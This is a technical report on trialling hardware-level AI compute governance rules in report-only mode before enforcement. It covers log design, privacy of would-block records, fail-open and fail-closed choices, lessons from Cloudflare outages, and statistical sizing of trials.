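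A cluster-size rule can work by withholding encryption keys. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for the data it sends and gives that key only to approved chips, so other chips cannot read the data.

Suppose the candidate rule allows clusters of 1,000 chips and an operator connects 1,200. A report-only version would issue keys to all 1,200 and record that it would have refused 200. But this works only if the whole cluster already encrypts its traffic, which is a real change. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything sent over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring chips, would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100 chip's computing power. Network switches that perform calculations on passing data would also need guarantee processors to read it. An older chip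 without a guarantee processor could not join the cluster. The job might therefore fail even though, according to the log, the rule had blocked nothing.

The rule authority could split this into two changes. It would first introduce encryption in stages, with every chip approved, and treat that as a binding change. It could then test the list of approved connections in report-only mode.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to keep network communication below 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group of chips. In report-only mode, a chip could record each time a job exceeded that speed, but not how well the job would have run under the limit, because the developer might have rewritten the software to send less data. If a manufacturer built the limit into the hardware, a chip could never exceed it, so a report-only mode would be impossible.

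The simplest trial of a rule requiring encrypted weights would let a model leave the chip unencrypted and record where it went. That would identify destinations the rule would have cut off, such as a backup server with no guarantee processor, but it would not show whether approved destinations could decrypt the model. To test decryption, the chip could send an encrypted copy alongside the ordinary one. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every test copy would add two terabytes of traffic. The ordinary copy would also remain unprotected after the trial, and a later rule could not recover it.

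The chip's part in testing an operating licence seems easier, because the chip can compare the expiry date with its clock and record that it would have stopped. That record is useful only if the authority is issuing licences and operators are installing them. An operator who knows that nothing will happen at expiry may not renew, and the log will then show lapses that would not occur under enforcement.

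Some designs combine the check and its enforcement in a single step. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip to stop it from running without authorisation. To test a new licensing scheme on such a chip, the authority would have to keep a real licence in force and add a test licence whose expiry the chip would record without shutting down.

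### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

A report-only rule can stop machines even though it blocks nothing, because the machines still have to run it. One firewall rule in "simulate" mode exhausted the processors of Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for websites, and took its service down worldwide for 27 minutes (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*).

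The rule was meant to detect attacks that insert hostile scripts into web pages. It used a regular expression, a pattern that software compares with text. Part of the pattern amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". There are many ways to divide a text among those parts, and the software tried them one after another, going back each time an attempt failed. It needed 23 steps to match `x=x`, and 555 when there were twenty x's after the equals sign.

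An engineer merged the approved change at 13:31 UTC, and it passed automated tests at 13:37. At 13:42 an automatic process, which normally took a few seconds, sent it to Cloudflare's entire network. Use of the processors that handled web traffic rose to nearly 100 per cent, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The first alert came three minutes after the release. Cloudflare lost about 80 per cent of its traffic, and some staff suspected a new kind of attack.

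By 14:00 engineers had traced the problem to the firewall. They shut the firewall down worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. After testing a fix in one city, they turned the firewall back on at 14:52.

Simulate mode and the tests had both worked as intended. The rule blocked no requests, and the tests checked which requests the firewall blocked, not how much processor time it used. A few weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against runaway patterns while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

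Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with a site that only its employees used. It exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks, although this rule was not urgent. The outage then slowed the repair because engineers needed Cloudflare's own login service, which was down, to reach the control panel.

Afterwards, the company restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules for similar patterns. It also planned to measure processor use in its tests, switch to matching software with a guaranteed limit on running time, and release rules in stages except during active attacks.

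### Preventing a candidate rule from stopping the chip

AI chips already contain a helper processor whose failure can stop the whole chip. Nvidia's version, the GPU System Processor, takes over some management tasks from the server. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines its failures on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 855 days, the processor failed to respond 2,136 times across 848 chips. About 99 per cent of these errors either recurred or left the chip unusable. Recovery meant restarting the server, and in one case this took 23 hours.

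Faulty firmware and demanding workloads can both cause these errors. Petrie and Aarne consider processors on the AI chip, including those behind the GPU System Processor, especially promising candidates for a guarantee processor because they have direct access to the chip's work. A badly written rule on one of these processors could have the same effect as the errors on Delta.

A time and memory budget, such as 50 milliseconds and 64 megabytes for each evaluation of B, would limit the damage. If B needed more, the guarantee processor would stop the evaluation, record the overrun and let the job continue. The same budget should apply once the rule binds, or the trial will not show how often the rule runs out of time.

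Engineers also have to decide what happens when the system reaches its limit. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a system for detecting automated visitors that had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. A database change filled its data file with duplicates, which pushed the number above 200. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019.

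Running two rulesets at once takes more computing capacity than running one. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck one unit's work. If one ruleset is a classifier that uses most of this capacity, the other will not fit beside it, so designers would need to reserve capacity for trials before the chip is manufactured.

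The chip would also need a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts a program when it stops sending regular signals, in case the software that applies the budget freezes. The watchdog should restart only the part of the guarantee processor that runs B, because restarting the whole processor could erase the keys the chip shares with its neighbours and crash the job. If B kept failing, the chip would remove it and record why.

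Removing B also needs testing. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare switched off an internal tool that ran trial firewall rules. The switch skipped the rules correctly, but an older version of the company's software then looked for their results and crashed when there were none. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025).

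B should also be isolated from the data path and work on a copy of the data, so that it cannot delay the original. Petrie and Aarne describe a simple interlock that would suit this purpose. It reads passing data from a buffer and leaves the encryption to other hardware. The log should also have a limit, because a single memory fault on Delta produced more than a million duplicate log entries in 17 days.

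Even with these protections, the rule authority should load B on a few chips first. Cloudflare had planned staged releases for firewall rules after 2019, but it acknowledges in *Code Orange* (2025) that both 2025 outages began with other configuration changes that reached the whole network at once. It has since built a system that releases such changes gradually and reverses them if problems appear, and it reports that most internal configuration changes now go out this way (Cloudflare, 2026).

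A small first group will not reveal every problem of scale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of a job's operations might grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or 1 megabyte per second for a job on 100 chips and 1 gigabyte per second for a job on 100,000. An evaluator that kept the whole record on every guarantee processor could work in the smaller job but overwhelm the processors in the larger one. Later groups therefore need to include some of the largest clusters.

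### When the rule arrives as a firmware update

Delivering a report-only rule can also stop chips. If B is part of a firmware update, the operator has to install the update, and a chip that fails to restart afterwards is out of use even if B is in report-only mode. The update lifetime still applies.

Suppose an operator's current ruleset expires on 1 April. On 1 March, the rule authority issues a replacement that renews rule A and adds rule B in report-only mode. The operator tries the update on a few chips and finds that B crashes the guarantee processor during its main workload. If the operator refuses the update, the rest of its chips will lock or fall back to a restrictive baseline on 1 April. If it accepts, those chips may crash and cannot return to the old version. A licence that requires the new version would put the operator in the same position.

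The rule authority can avoid this by signing B as a separate package. A would renew on its usual schedule, and an operator could remove B without affecting A's expiry date. When the trial ended, the chips would stop evaluating B. If participation had to be compulsory, the authority could still sign a version of the update without B and give it to operators who had documented a fault.

Approvers also need to check everything else in the update. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who must sign future updates, and that change would take effect on installation even if the update's only new usage rule was in report-only mode.

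### Failing open or failing closed

An evaluator may give no verdict because it has crashed, run out of time or found a value missing. A chip that fails open then lets the job continue, while one that fails closed treats the error as a violation. B always fails open during a trial, but the chip should still record errors separately from violations, because the authority will have to choose how the chip handles errors before the rule binds.

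The log should also distinguish types of error. The Kubernetes setting for failed checks covers compilation errors, run-time errors and misconfigurations, according to the reference page from OKD, a version of Kubernetes. On a chip, a misconfiguration might affect every operator with the same landmark, while a run-time error might affect only one unusual workload.

An evaluator that returns an ordinary result after an error is especially dangerous. During the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, and customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people, Prince writes. A location evaluator that returned a distance of zero after an error would instead pass every chip. The pseudocode therefore has a separate "error" verdict.

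The case for failing closed is that the operator controls the workload. If a crash lets a job continue, an operator who wants to break the rule can look for a workload that crashes the evaluator. A chip version of Boot Audit on Failure would have the same weakness.

The case for failing open is that an honest operator can have crashes too, possibly on many chips at once. The errors on Delta occurred about once per chip every 340 days of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 chips would have nearly 60 a day. If evaluators crashed as often and failed closed, a job using the whole fleet would stop about every 25 minutes. Interruptions would probably be less frequent than that, because some of Delta's errors were repeats of the same fault.

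Better hardware would help only partly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that manufacturers can reduce the risk of faulty security blocks with the techniques they use for other parts of a chip. This argument applies less well to rules that change every few months than to a fixed circuit. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. This would protect against a fault in one processor, but a badly written rule could crash all three.

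Cloudflare now tries a third option first, which it calls "fail stale". If new configuration data is unusable, its systems keep using the last version that worked. If there isn't one, they fail open or closed depending on the service. A chip could similarly keep A after B becomes binding and return to A if B crashes. An operator who deliberately crashed B would still be subject to A. The method is weaker if B was written to close a loophole in A. If there was no earlier rule, it amounts to failing open.

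The best choice also depends on whether the authority can correct a mistake later. A chip in a forbidden country will probably still be there next week, so a location rule could fall back to the old ruleset for a few days while engineers investigate. But once a developer has finished training a model, stopping the chips does not remove the model, which is a reason for compute limits to fail closed, at least for runs near the limit. A false block would also idle the most chips in these runs, so the chip should save the job's progress and pause the job without locking. The developer can then resume the run if the evaluator was at fault.

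## What to log and how to collect it without exposing workloads

Testing a rule in report-only mode can expose more about an operator's work than enforcing it. A chip that enforces a rule can check its location or operation count and block a job without sending any information outside the data centre. In report-only mode, the chip blocks nothing, so the trial produces nothing but a record, which is useful only if someone who can change the rule learns what it contains.

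Report-only mode is hard to reconcile with two of Dalrymple's requirements for flexHEG, because a would-block record has to leave the site somehow. Owners should be able to trust that no authority can use the hardware to monitor them covertly, even with later firmware. The core functions should also work behind a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A location check, by contrast, can meet both requirements, because a chip could check its position against signed satellite broadcasts without sending anything back.

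Logging is not covert if the owner knows about it and can read each record before the chip sends it. Petrie and colleagues want guarantee processors to encrypt data so that only the intended recipient can read it. If that recipient is the rule authority, the owner cannot see what the chip is sending, so the chip should first give the owner an unencrypted copy. Nvidia offers similar visibility into the software agent for Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring service. It publishes the agent's source code and lets owners write sample output to a local file.

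### What each field gives away

A would-block record needs enough detail for the rule authority to tell a false block from a real violation, but each field that helps also reveals something about the operator.

| Field | Why the rule authority wants it | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruleset version** | To know which draft of the rule produced the verdict | Which firmware the operator runs, and so which known flaws it has not patched |
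| **Clause** | To find the part of the rule that needs correcting | The type of work, if the clause covers a particular training method |
| **Reason code** | To separate violations from timeouts and missing values | Which workloads make the evaluator fail |
| **Job identifier** | To avoid counting one long run thousands of times | How long a run lasts and how often it restarts |
| **Time** | To connect faults with updates or outages | When a developer starts and finishes training |
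| **Chips affected** | To estimate the disruption that enforcement would cause | The size of the cluster |
| **Input values** | To see why the evaluator reached its verdict | The chip's location, the operation count or a model's test scores |

The fields reveal more in combination. Suppose a candidate rule sets a limit of 5 × 10^25 operations, and a run on 16,000 chips passes it on 3 March. By 2 May, the count recorded under the same job identifier is 10^26. Anyone who reads these records can calculate that the developer is adding about 8 × 10^23 operations a day and, at that rate, will reach 2 × 10^26 at the end of August. A rival could plan its own release around that date.

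Input values are usually both the most sensitive and the most useful field to log. The landmark and delay in each record revealed the mistyped latency table. Verdicts alone would have shown only that 20,000 chips had failed a location check, which would also happen if the chips had been smuggled.

The authority can often manage with less precise data. Delays rounded to the nearest 5 milliseconds would still have made a 4-millisecond limit look suspicious. The guarantee processor could replace the job's name with a random identifier that changes every week. This would still prevent most double counting but make it harder to track a run over months. Times could be recorded only to the hour.

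Nvidia's *data collection rationale* for Fleet Intelligence, an existing service, lists every field the service collects and why. The service's agent records each chip's serial number, the server's public and private internet addresses, power use, the share of time the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are busy, and the traffic between neighbouring chips. Most of the reasons concern maintenance. For instance, the serial number is used for warranties and inventories.

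Readings collected for maintenance can also reveal what kind of workload is running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished AI training from other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy using nine basic readings, such as power and temperature, taken once a second.

The purpose of a log can change too. In December 2025 Nvidia described the service as optional and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Less than a year later, it announced a requirement for overseas neoclouds that is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for export-control audits. Operators in a rule trial have reason to ask for written limits on who may use the records, for what, and for how long, especially if a regulator could later use them as evidence of a violation.

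### From 86 terabytes a day to 480 megabytes

The volume of data depends on whether the chips log all their work or only verdicts. Petrie and Aarne envision a full log that describes about ten kernels (small programs that each perform one step of a calculation) per second on each chip, at a kilobyte per kernel. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 gigabyte per second, or about 86 terabytes a day. If each chip instead produced a 200-byte verdict every hour, the fleet would produce 480 megabytes a day (100,000 × 24 × 200 bytes), or 1/180,000 as much.

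Storing the full log would still cost little compared with renting the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses prices of $90 for a two-terabyte drive and $2 an hour for an H100 chip. At those prices, the drives for a 90-day log would cost about $350,000, while renting the chips for the same period would cost $432 million. Cost is therefore a weak reason to discard the full log. The risk to the operator's secrets is a stronger reason to limit what leaves the site.

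A large outgoing log could hide a stolen model. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. Sending it out would take 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but more than 11 years at 480 megabytes a day, even if the log contained nothing else. But an attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only the encryption key, which is 32 bytes long and would fit inside one verdict.

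The format of the log can close most of that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) points out that precise times, temperatures and fan speeds can carry hidden data, because nobody can check afterwards what the true values were. A verdict should leave these out or round them heavily. Before each message leaves, the operator should also be able to recompute it from its own copy of the record and confirm that the two match. Signatures can leak data too, because some types include a random number that a compromised chip could choose to encode a secret. A type that allows only one valid signature per message avoids this.

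### Keeping the records on site

Petrie and Aarne suggest storing logs locally and exporting them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. This protects the operator well, but it suits enforcement better than a trial. A false block in report-only mode doesn't stop any work, so there may never be an incident to prompt an export. The trial would need another trigger, such as a chip reporting that its would-block records had passed a set number.

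Another option, only a proposal so far, is to give regulators access to chip logs after a set delay, so that developers worry less about losing their newest methods. The delay has to be short compared with the life of the ruleset. If rulesets expire after three months and the logs arrive three months late, regulators will be reading about a ruleset that no longer runs.

Baker and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have long read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. They suggest also letting the owner examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions. However, if logs can be read only on site, an analyst can't compare sites side by side. If a rule wrongly flagged three jobs at each of 50 data centres, a combined log would show the pattern, but an inspector at any one site might dismiss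 three records as noise.

An operator that stores its own logs could edit them before the inspector arrives. Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to detect such edits for all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A device at the boundary hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. The inspector can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges will find at least one false record with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96 per cent, however many records there are.

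The same method would work for would-block records, but it is much weaker at detecting a few targeted edits. A fleet of 100,000 chips produces 2.4 million hourly verdicts a day. If the operator had falsified 20 of them, 3,200 challenges would have less than a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. Hashes protect a record only after the chip has written it, so they can't show that the evaluator's measurements were correct.

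Combining these methods is probably the most practical arrangement. Short verdicts would leave the site, and the full input values would stay there under a hash. If the verdicts showed a strange pattern, the authority would ask about it. Baker and colleagues describe a similar sequence for ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and wider outside access to the developer's information only if those fail. Ten full records would have been enough to resolve the case of the mistyped latency table.

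Some operators will refuse to show even ten records of a secret project. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could instead write a small, harmless program that triggers the same false verdict. This would work for a classifier that mistakes one pattern of memory use for another, but it would help little with a fault that appears only when 50,000 chips work together.

### Sending totals instead of records

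Guarantee processors could also combine their results before anything leaves the site. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that many devices could jointly certify that a model used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. In a trial, the processors at a site could add up their results and sign the totals, such as 480,000 location checks with 20,000 violations.

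The authority can use totals to answer only the questions it chose in advance. If the chips counted violations separately for each landmark, the authority could use the totals to find the mistyped entry. If they kept only one count for the whole rule, the authority would have to change the log format and wait for new data. Signed totals also identify the site or operator they come from, so a count of 20,000 violations could be traced to a named company.

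Secure aggregation hides each participant's numbers from everyone and reveals only their sum. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed for collecting performance data from AI chips. Each chip encrypts its counts with the chip designer's public key and sends them to a separate aggregation server. With this type of encryption, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the original numbers. If one chip sends an encrypted 3 and another an encrypted 5, the server can multiply them without being able to read either, and the designer decrypts the result as 8.

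McDougall and colleagues estimate that one server costing about $5,500 a year could handle 100,000 chips. They tested Penrose on 32 A100 chips and used 100 machines to imitate the network traffic of 100,000. Encryption expands a one-kilobyte set of counts to 32 kilobytes, so daily reports from 100,000 chips would total 3.2 gigabytes a day. That is several times more than the plain verdicts but still easy to send. Penrose is a prototype, but a related method has been widely used. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google collected statistics from exposure-notification apps by splitting each phone's data between two independently run servers.

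Three features of Penrose would need to change for a rule trial. It routes reports through Tor, a network that hides the sender, so the authority could not tell which chips had stopped reporting. A trial could drop Tor but keep the encryption, so that the server's owner could see which chips had reported but not what they reported. Penrose also assumes that the server's owner and the chip designer do not collude, since together they could decrypt each chip's counts. Operators might accept this assumption only if they chose who ran the server. Finally, Penrose measures only one kernel in 10,000, because this slowed programs by an average of 0.045 per cent, compared with 7.55 per cent when it measured one in 1,000. Sparse sampling works when thousands of people run the same programs, but the largest training run in a fleet may be the only one of its kind.

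Differential privacy adds random noise to a published total so that nobody can use the total to tell whether a particular participant was included. The US Census Bureau used it to publish results from the 2020 census. McDougall and colleagues rejected it because the noise spoiled the detailed measurements they wanted.

In a rule trial, the amount of noise that differential privacy adds to a count depends on whether each participant is a chip or an operator. In a common version, the average size of the noise is the most that one participant could change the count, divided by a number that sets the strength of the protection. If that number is 1, protecting a single chip would change a count of 20,000 violations by about one, while protecting an operator with 20,000 chips would change it by about 20,000, which could hide the whole incident. Differential privacy therefore works well for concealing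 individual chips, but operators mostly want to conceal what a whole cluster is doing.

### Telling "no violations" from "no reports"

An empty log may mean that every job complied, or that the evaluator crashed, the network failed or the operator blocked the messages. The authority can separate these cases by requiring a heartbeat, a signed message that each chip sends on schedule even when it has nothing to report. A daily heartbeat for a chip that runs a check every hour might look like this:

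```
chip 7f3a    message 412    candidate ruleset B, fingerprint 9c41
checks 24    allow 23    violation 0    error 1
```

The counters show that the evaluator ran and that one check produced no verdict. Across 100,000 chips, the authority should receive 2.4 million check results a day. If it receives 2.28 million, 5 per cent are missing. The cause could be scattered network trouble or 5,000 chips in one building that stopped reporting, and the chip numbers would show which.

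Message numbers help explain a gap in the log. Suppose a chip sends one message a day, and none arrive for a month after message 412. The next to arrive will be number 413 if the chip was switched off for repair, or about 442 if it kept running while something blocked its messages. This works only if the chip keeps the counter in protected memory, where the operator cannot reset it.

Regular messages of a fixed size also protect the operator. If chips sent a message only after a violation, anyone watching the network could tell when violations happened, even without reading the messages.

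A heartbeat is only as trustworthy as the software that sends it, so the authority also needs attestation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already uses attestation. Each chip signs measurements of its own firmware and configuration, and a remote service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand. They cover its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the older Hopper generation, which the rest of the service supports. A trial on a mixed fleet would therefore have weaker evidence from the Hopper chips.

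Genuine firmware can still receive false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on hardware that prevents an operator from disabling, altering or faking the readings. McDougall and colleagues note that each H100 has a unique built-in key that could sign its performance counters, which would at least show that the readings came from a real chip.

The authority also has to decide what to do when a chip's heartbeats stop. Refusing to renew the chip's operating licence until the missing reports arrive would be effective, but a broken network connection could then stop lawful work, and the trial would no longer be report-only. A milder response would be to list the chips that have stopped reporting, ask the operator to account for them, and leave them out of the results until it does.

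### Sites that send nothing out

At a site behind a data diode, the candidate rule can come in over the network but the heartbeats cannot go out, so the chips would have to keep signed running totals and a person would have to carry the results out. Hourly verdicts from 100,000 chips over 90 days come to 43 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Security staff may object to any storage device leaving such a site. A printed page of totals would be easier to check, but it could still leak secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key fits in 78 decimal digits. The operator should recompute every figure from the local log before releasing the page. Having an inspector read the log on site avoids most of the problem, if the inspector's notes go through the same check.

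With this protection, the authority might learn only after several weeks that a rule was failing, or that some chips had never run it. Dalrymple wanted diodes for very high-risk AI systems in particular, so leaving sites with diodes out of the trial would exclude some of the workloads that matter most.

### Running a new rule over old logs

Petrie and Aarne propose replay as a way to catch past violations, but it can also remove false blocks. After correcting the latency table, the authority could run the stored delays through the new version and see all 20,000 violations disappear within minutes. This would work only if the chips had stored the delays, because a verdict of "violation" cannot be recalculated without them.

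Replaying an old log can substitute for a live trial when the log contains every input the new rule needs and the change affects only how the evaluator judges those inputs. For example, if a compute limit were lowered from 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25, reliable final counts for last year's training runs would show which ones exceeded the new limit, so there would be no need to wait months for new runs to finish.

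A live trial is still necessary when a measurement is missing from the old log or was taken too rarely. For example, a classifier that needs ten readings a second cannot use a log with only one. Replay on an ordinary server also does not test the load on the guarantee processor, so it might miss a fault like the one that exhausted Cloudflare's processors in 2019. Old logs also become less representative as developers change their software, so a classifier that performed perfectly on last spring's jobs could fail on a training method introduced in the autumn.

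Replay also makes it harder to limit how long operators keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators who have to retain sensitive data, such as users' prompts, store it only briefly, perhaps for days, to reduce the risk of leaks. But an authority that wants to test next year's rules needs logs that go back months. Random sampling, which they also suggest, could help. The inspecting party picks records at random by their hashes, without seeing the contents, and the operator keeps only those. A 1 per cent sample would reduce the 90-day full log from 7.8 petabytes to 78 terabytes. It would be enough to estimate how often a common type of job broke a new rule, but would probably miss a rare type.

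The operator can run the replay on its own premises. The authority would send in the new evaluator, the operator's machines would run it over the stored logs, and only the totals would leave. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could review the logs in the same way, and that the developer could confirm that no extra information got out. This would work even behind a data diode, because the rule goes in and the operator can check the few numbers that come out. An operator that agreed to log its work for one rule might object to the authority applying later rules to the same records, so the terms of the trial should specify whether replay is allowed.

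## Sizing the trial and reading its results

A trial in which every chip reports on time and none records a violation is more reassuring if it contains more independent tests. A trial on 100,000 chips may contain only about 100 independent tests.

### The rule of three

If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Suppose a governance rule would wrongly block a proportion *p* of chips. The probability that *n* chips all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*n*. Any higher rate would very probably have left at least one record in the log. If none of 100,000 chips were wrongly blocked, the upper limit would be about 0.003 per cent.

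But an operator's chips share buildings, networks and software, and often work on the same job, so they tend to pass or fail together. The mistyped latency table affected 20,000 of 200,000 chips, all at one site. If that site had stayed out of the trial, the other 180,000 chips would all have passed. The rule of three would then have put the false-block rate below 0.002 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent.

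Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of chips per operator and ρ (rho) measures how closely the results of one operator's chips agree. ρ is 0 when one chip's result doesn't help predict the result of another chip from the same operator, and 1 when all of an operator's chips get the same result.

Suppose 50 operators have 2,000 chips each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.5, or about 1,000. Dividing 100,000 chips by 1,000 leaves an effective sample of about 100, and the upper limit rises from 0.003 per cent to 3 per cent. The table shows results for other fleets at the same ρ.

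| Operators | Chips per operator | Total chips | Effective sample | Upper limit on false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 995 | 0.3% |

The effective sample can never exceed the number of operators divided by ρ, so adding operators helps a great deal, while adding chips at the same 50 operators makes almost no difference. The trial still has to include large clusters because some faults appear only at scale, but they add little to the statistics.

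The authority can't estimate ρ from an empty log, because there are no failures to compare. It has to assume a value or take one from earlier trials. For a location rule, ρ is probably close to 1 within a site. For a random hardware fault it may be close to 0, and at 0.01 the 100,000 chips in the example would be equivalent to about 4,800 independent chips. Repeated checks of the same chip are also correlated. A chip that stays in one building for 90 days goes through 2,160 hourly location checks, but those after the first add little information.

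Workloads are clustered too. Fifty operators who run the same training software may be closer to one test than to 50. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar effect with chip models when they trained classifiers to recognise AI training from chip readings. Classifiers trained on a single model of consumer graphics card were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips, while those trained on eight chip models and tested on a ninth were at least 99 per cent accurate.

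The authority should therefore choose a varied group of participants. It should list the chip models, cluster sizes, countries and types of work that the rule will cover, and find at least a few operators for each. A random sample can miss rare types. If only one operator in 50 does a certain kind of work, a random sample of ten will leave it out four times in five.

### Volunteer fleets

The first operators to join a trial will probably be volunteers, and they may differ from the rest. A company with ordinary workloads and spare engineers risks little by joining. A company with secret projects, old chips or unusual software has more reason to refuse, and the rule may handle its jobs worst.

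Suppose 30 of 50 equally large operators volunteer, and the rule would wrongly block 0.1 per cent of their jobs but 2 per cent of the other 20 operators' jobs. The trial will record a rate of 0.1 per cent, although the rate for the whole fleet is 0.86 per cent. Adding more chips from the same volunteers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

Websites that use Content Security Policy (CSP) show how much a study of volunteers can leave out. In March 2016, Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi, in *Content Security Problems?*, visited the home pages of the million most popular websites and found 3,220 that enforced a policy. They had their browser send violation reports to their own server instead of relying on the sites to collect them. At 553 of the sites, the policy blocked something on the home page. Three-quarters of those sites (414) were not collecting reports,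 so a study that used only the reports sites chose to collect would have missed them.

However, about 20 per cent of the sites that collected reports had a violation, compared with 16 per cent of those that didn't collect them. A rule authority therefore can't safely assume that volunteers comply better than everyone else and adjust its results on that basis.

The simplest remedy is to choose operators at random and make the trial compulsory for them. If the authority cannot require participation, it could randomly pick a few operators that refused and pay them to run the rule on one cluster. Even five such operators would give some idea of whether the volunteers were typical. The authority could also give more weight to volunteers that resemble the operators that did not take part, but this corrects only for differences it knows about.

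### How long the trial should last

A trial has to last long enough for each type of work to occur at least once. For a small website, this can take two weeks. For *Why Is CSP Failing?* (2014), Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson ran report-only policies on four of their own sites. The policies allowed nothing, so every resource a page loaded would produce a report. On one personal site, nearly all the legitimate resources appeared within two days, but the last, an embedded YouTube video, took about two weeks. Larger sites can take far longer. GOV.UK, the British government's website, began enforcing its policy in summer 2023 after "a number of years" in report-only mode, according to Report URI, a company that collects violation reports for websites.

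Work on AI chips follows slower cycles. Every chip may pass a location rule for eleven months, and then some may fail it during an annual disaster drill, when an operator moves its work to a backup site in another country. A trial would need to run for a year to include that drill. To include quarterly jobs, it would need to run for at least three months, or six if the authority wants to observe each job twice.

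Limits on training compute are the slowest to test, because counting errors build up over a run. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a lawful run needs 9 × 10^25, but the evaluator overcounts by 20 per cent. The count reaches the limit when the run is 93 per cent complete, so if the run takes eight months, the false block doesn't appear until the eighth month.

Real violations can appear earlier. The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 3, a model that xAI released in February 2025, at 3.5 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. At a steady pace, it would have passed the 10^26 limit on day 26. A run of the same length that needed only 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have passed it on day 75. Some long runs stay far below the limit. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, trained for 133 days but used only 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

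Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2), because a developer who waits can use better chips and methods. Its central estimate is that runs will reach that length in May 2027, which implies about seven and a half months at the end of 2026. Applying the same growth rate to Grok 3's 90 days gives about five and a half months for the same date.

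A trial needs to observe runs from the beginning, because the chips start counting only when the trial starts. Suppose ten developers each start an eight-month run every eight months, with the starts spread evenly. A three-month trial would contain no complete runs, a nine-month trial about one, and a one-year trial five. A year is therefore a reasonable minimum for testing a compute limit, and it also covers annual jobs. If rulesets expire every three months, the authority would have to renew the trial three times without changing the evaluator.

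Even then, five complete runs are very few. If the rule wrongly blocked none of them, the true false-block rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. (The rule of three gives 60 per cent, but it is inaccurate for such small samples.) More runs should become available, as Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will reach the tens or hundreds by 2030. Twenty runs with no wrongful blocks would lower the upper limit to about 14 per cent.

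The authority can get more evidence by also running the evaluator with a much lower test limit. At Grok 3's pace, a run passes 10^24 operations in about six hours and 10^25 in less than three days. Hundreds of smaller jobs would reach these limits too, so the authority could compare the chips' counts with the operators' own figures many times. This would catch double counting and faulty restarts early, but a few full-length runs are still necessary to catch errors that appear only after months of accumulated repairs and restarts.

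A short trial would also record an unusual mix of work. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs or serving users. Thirty days of logs from such a company could contain thousands of experiments but no complete run of the kind the limit is meant to control.

### Planted violations

A would-block log doesn't record the violations that a rule misses, so running the trial longer won't reveal how many there were. To measure how often the rule misses violations, the authority needs to test it on violations it already knows about.

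A planted violation is a deliberate breach that the authority and an operator agree to stage during the trial. If the evaluator catches every planted violation, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its miss rate.

| Planted violations, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

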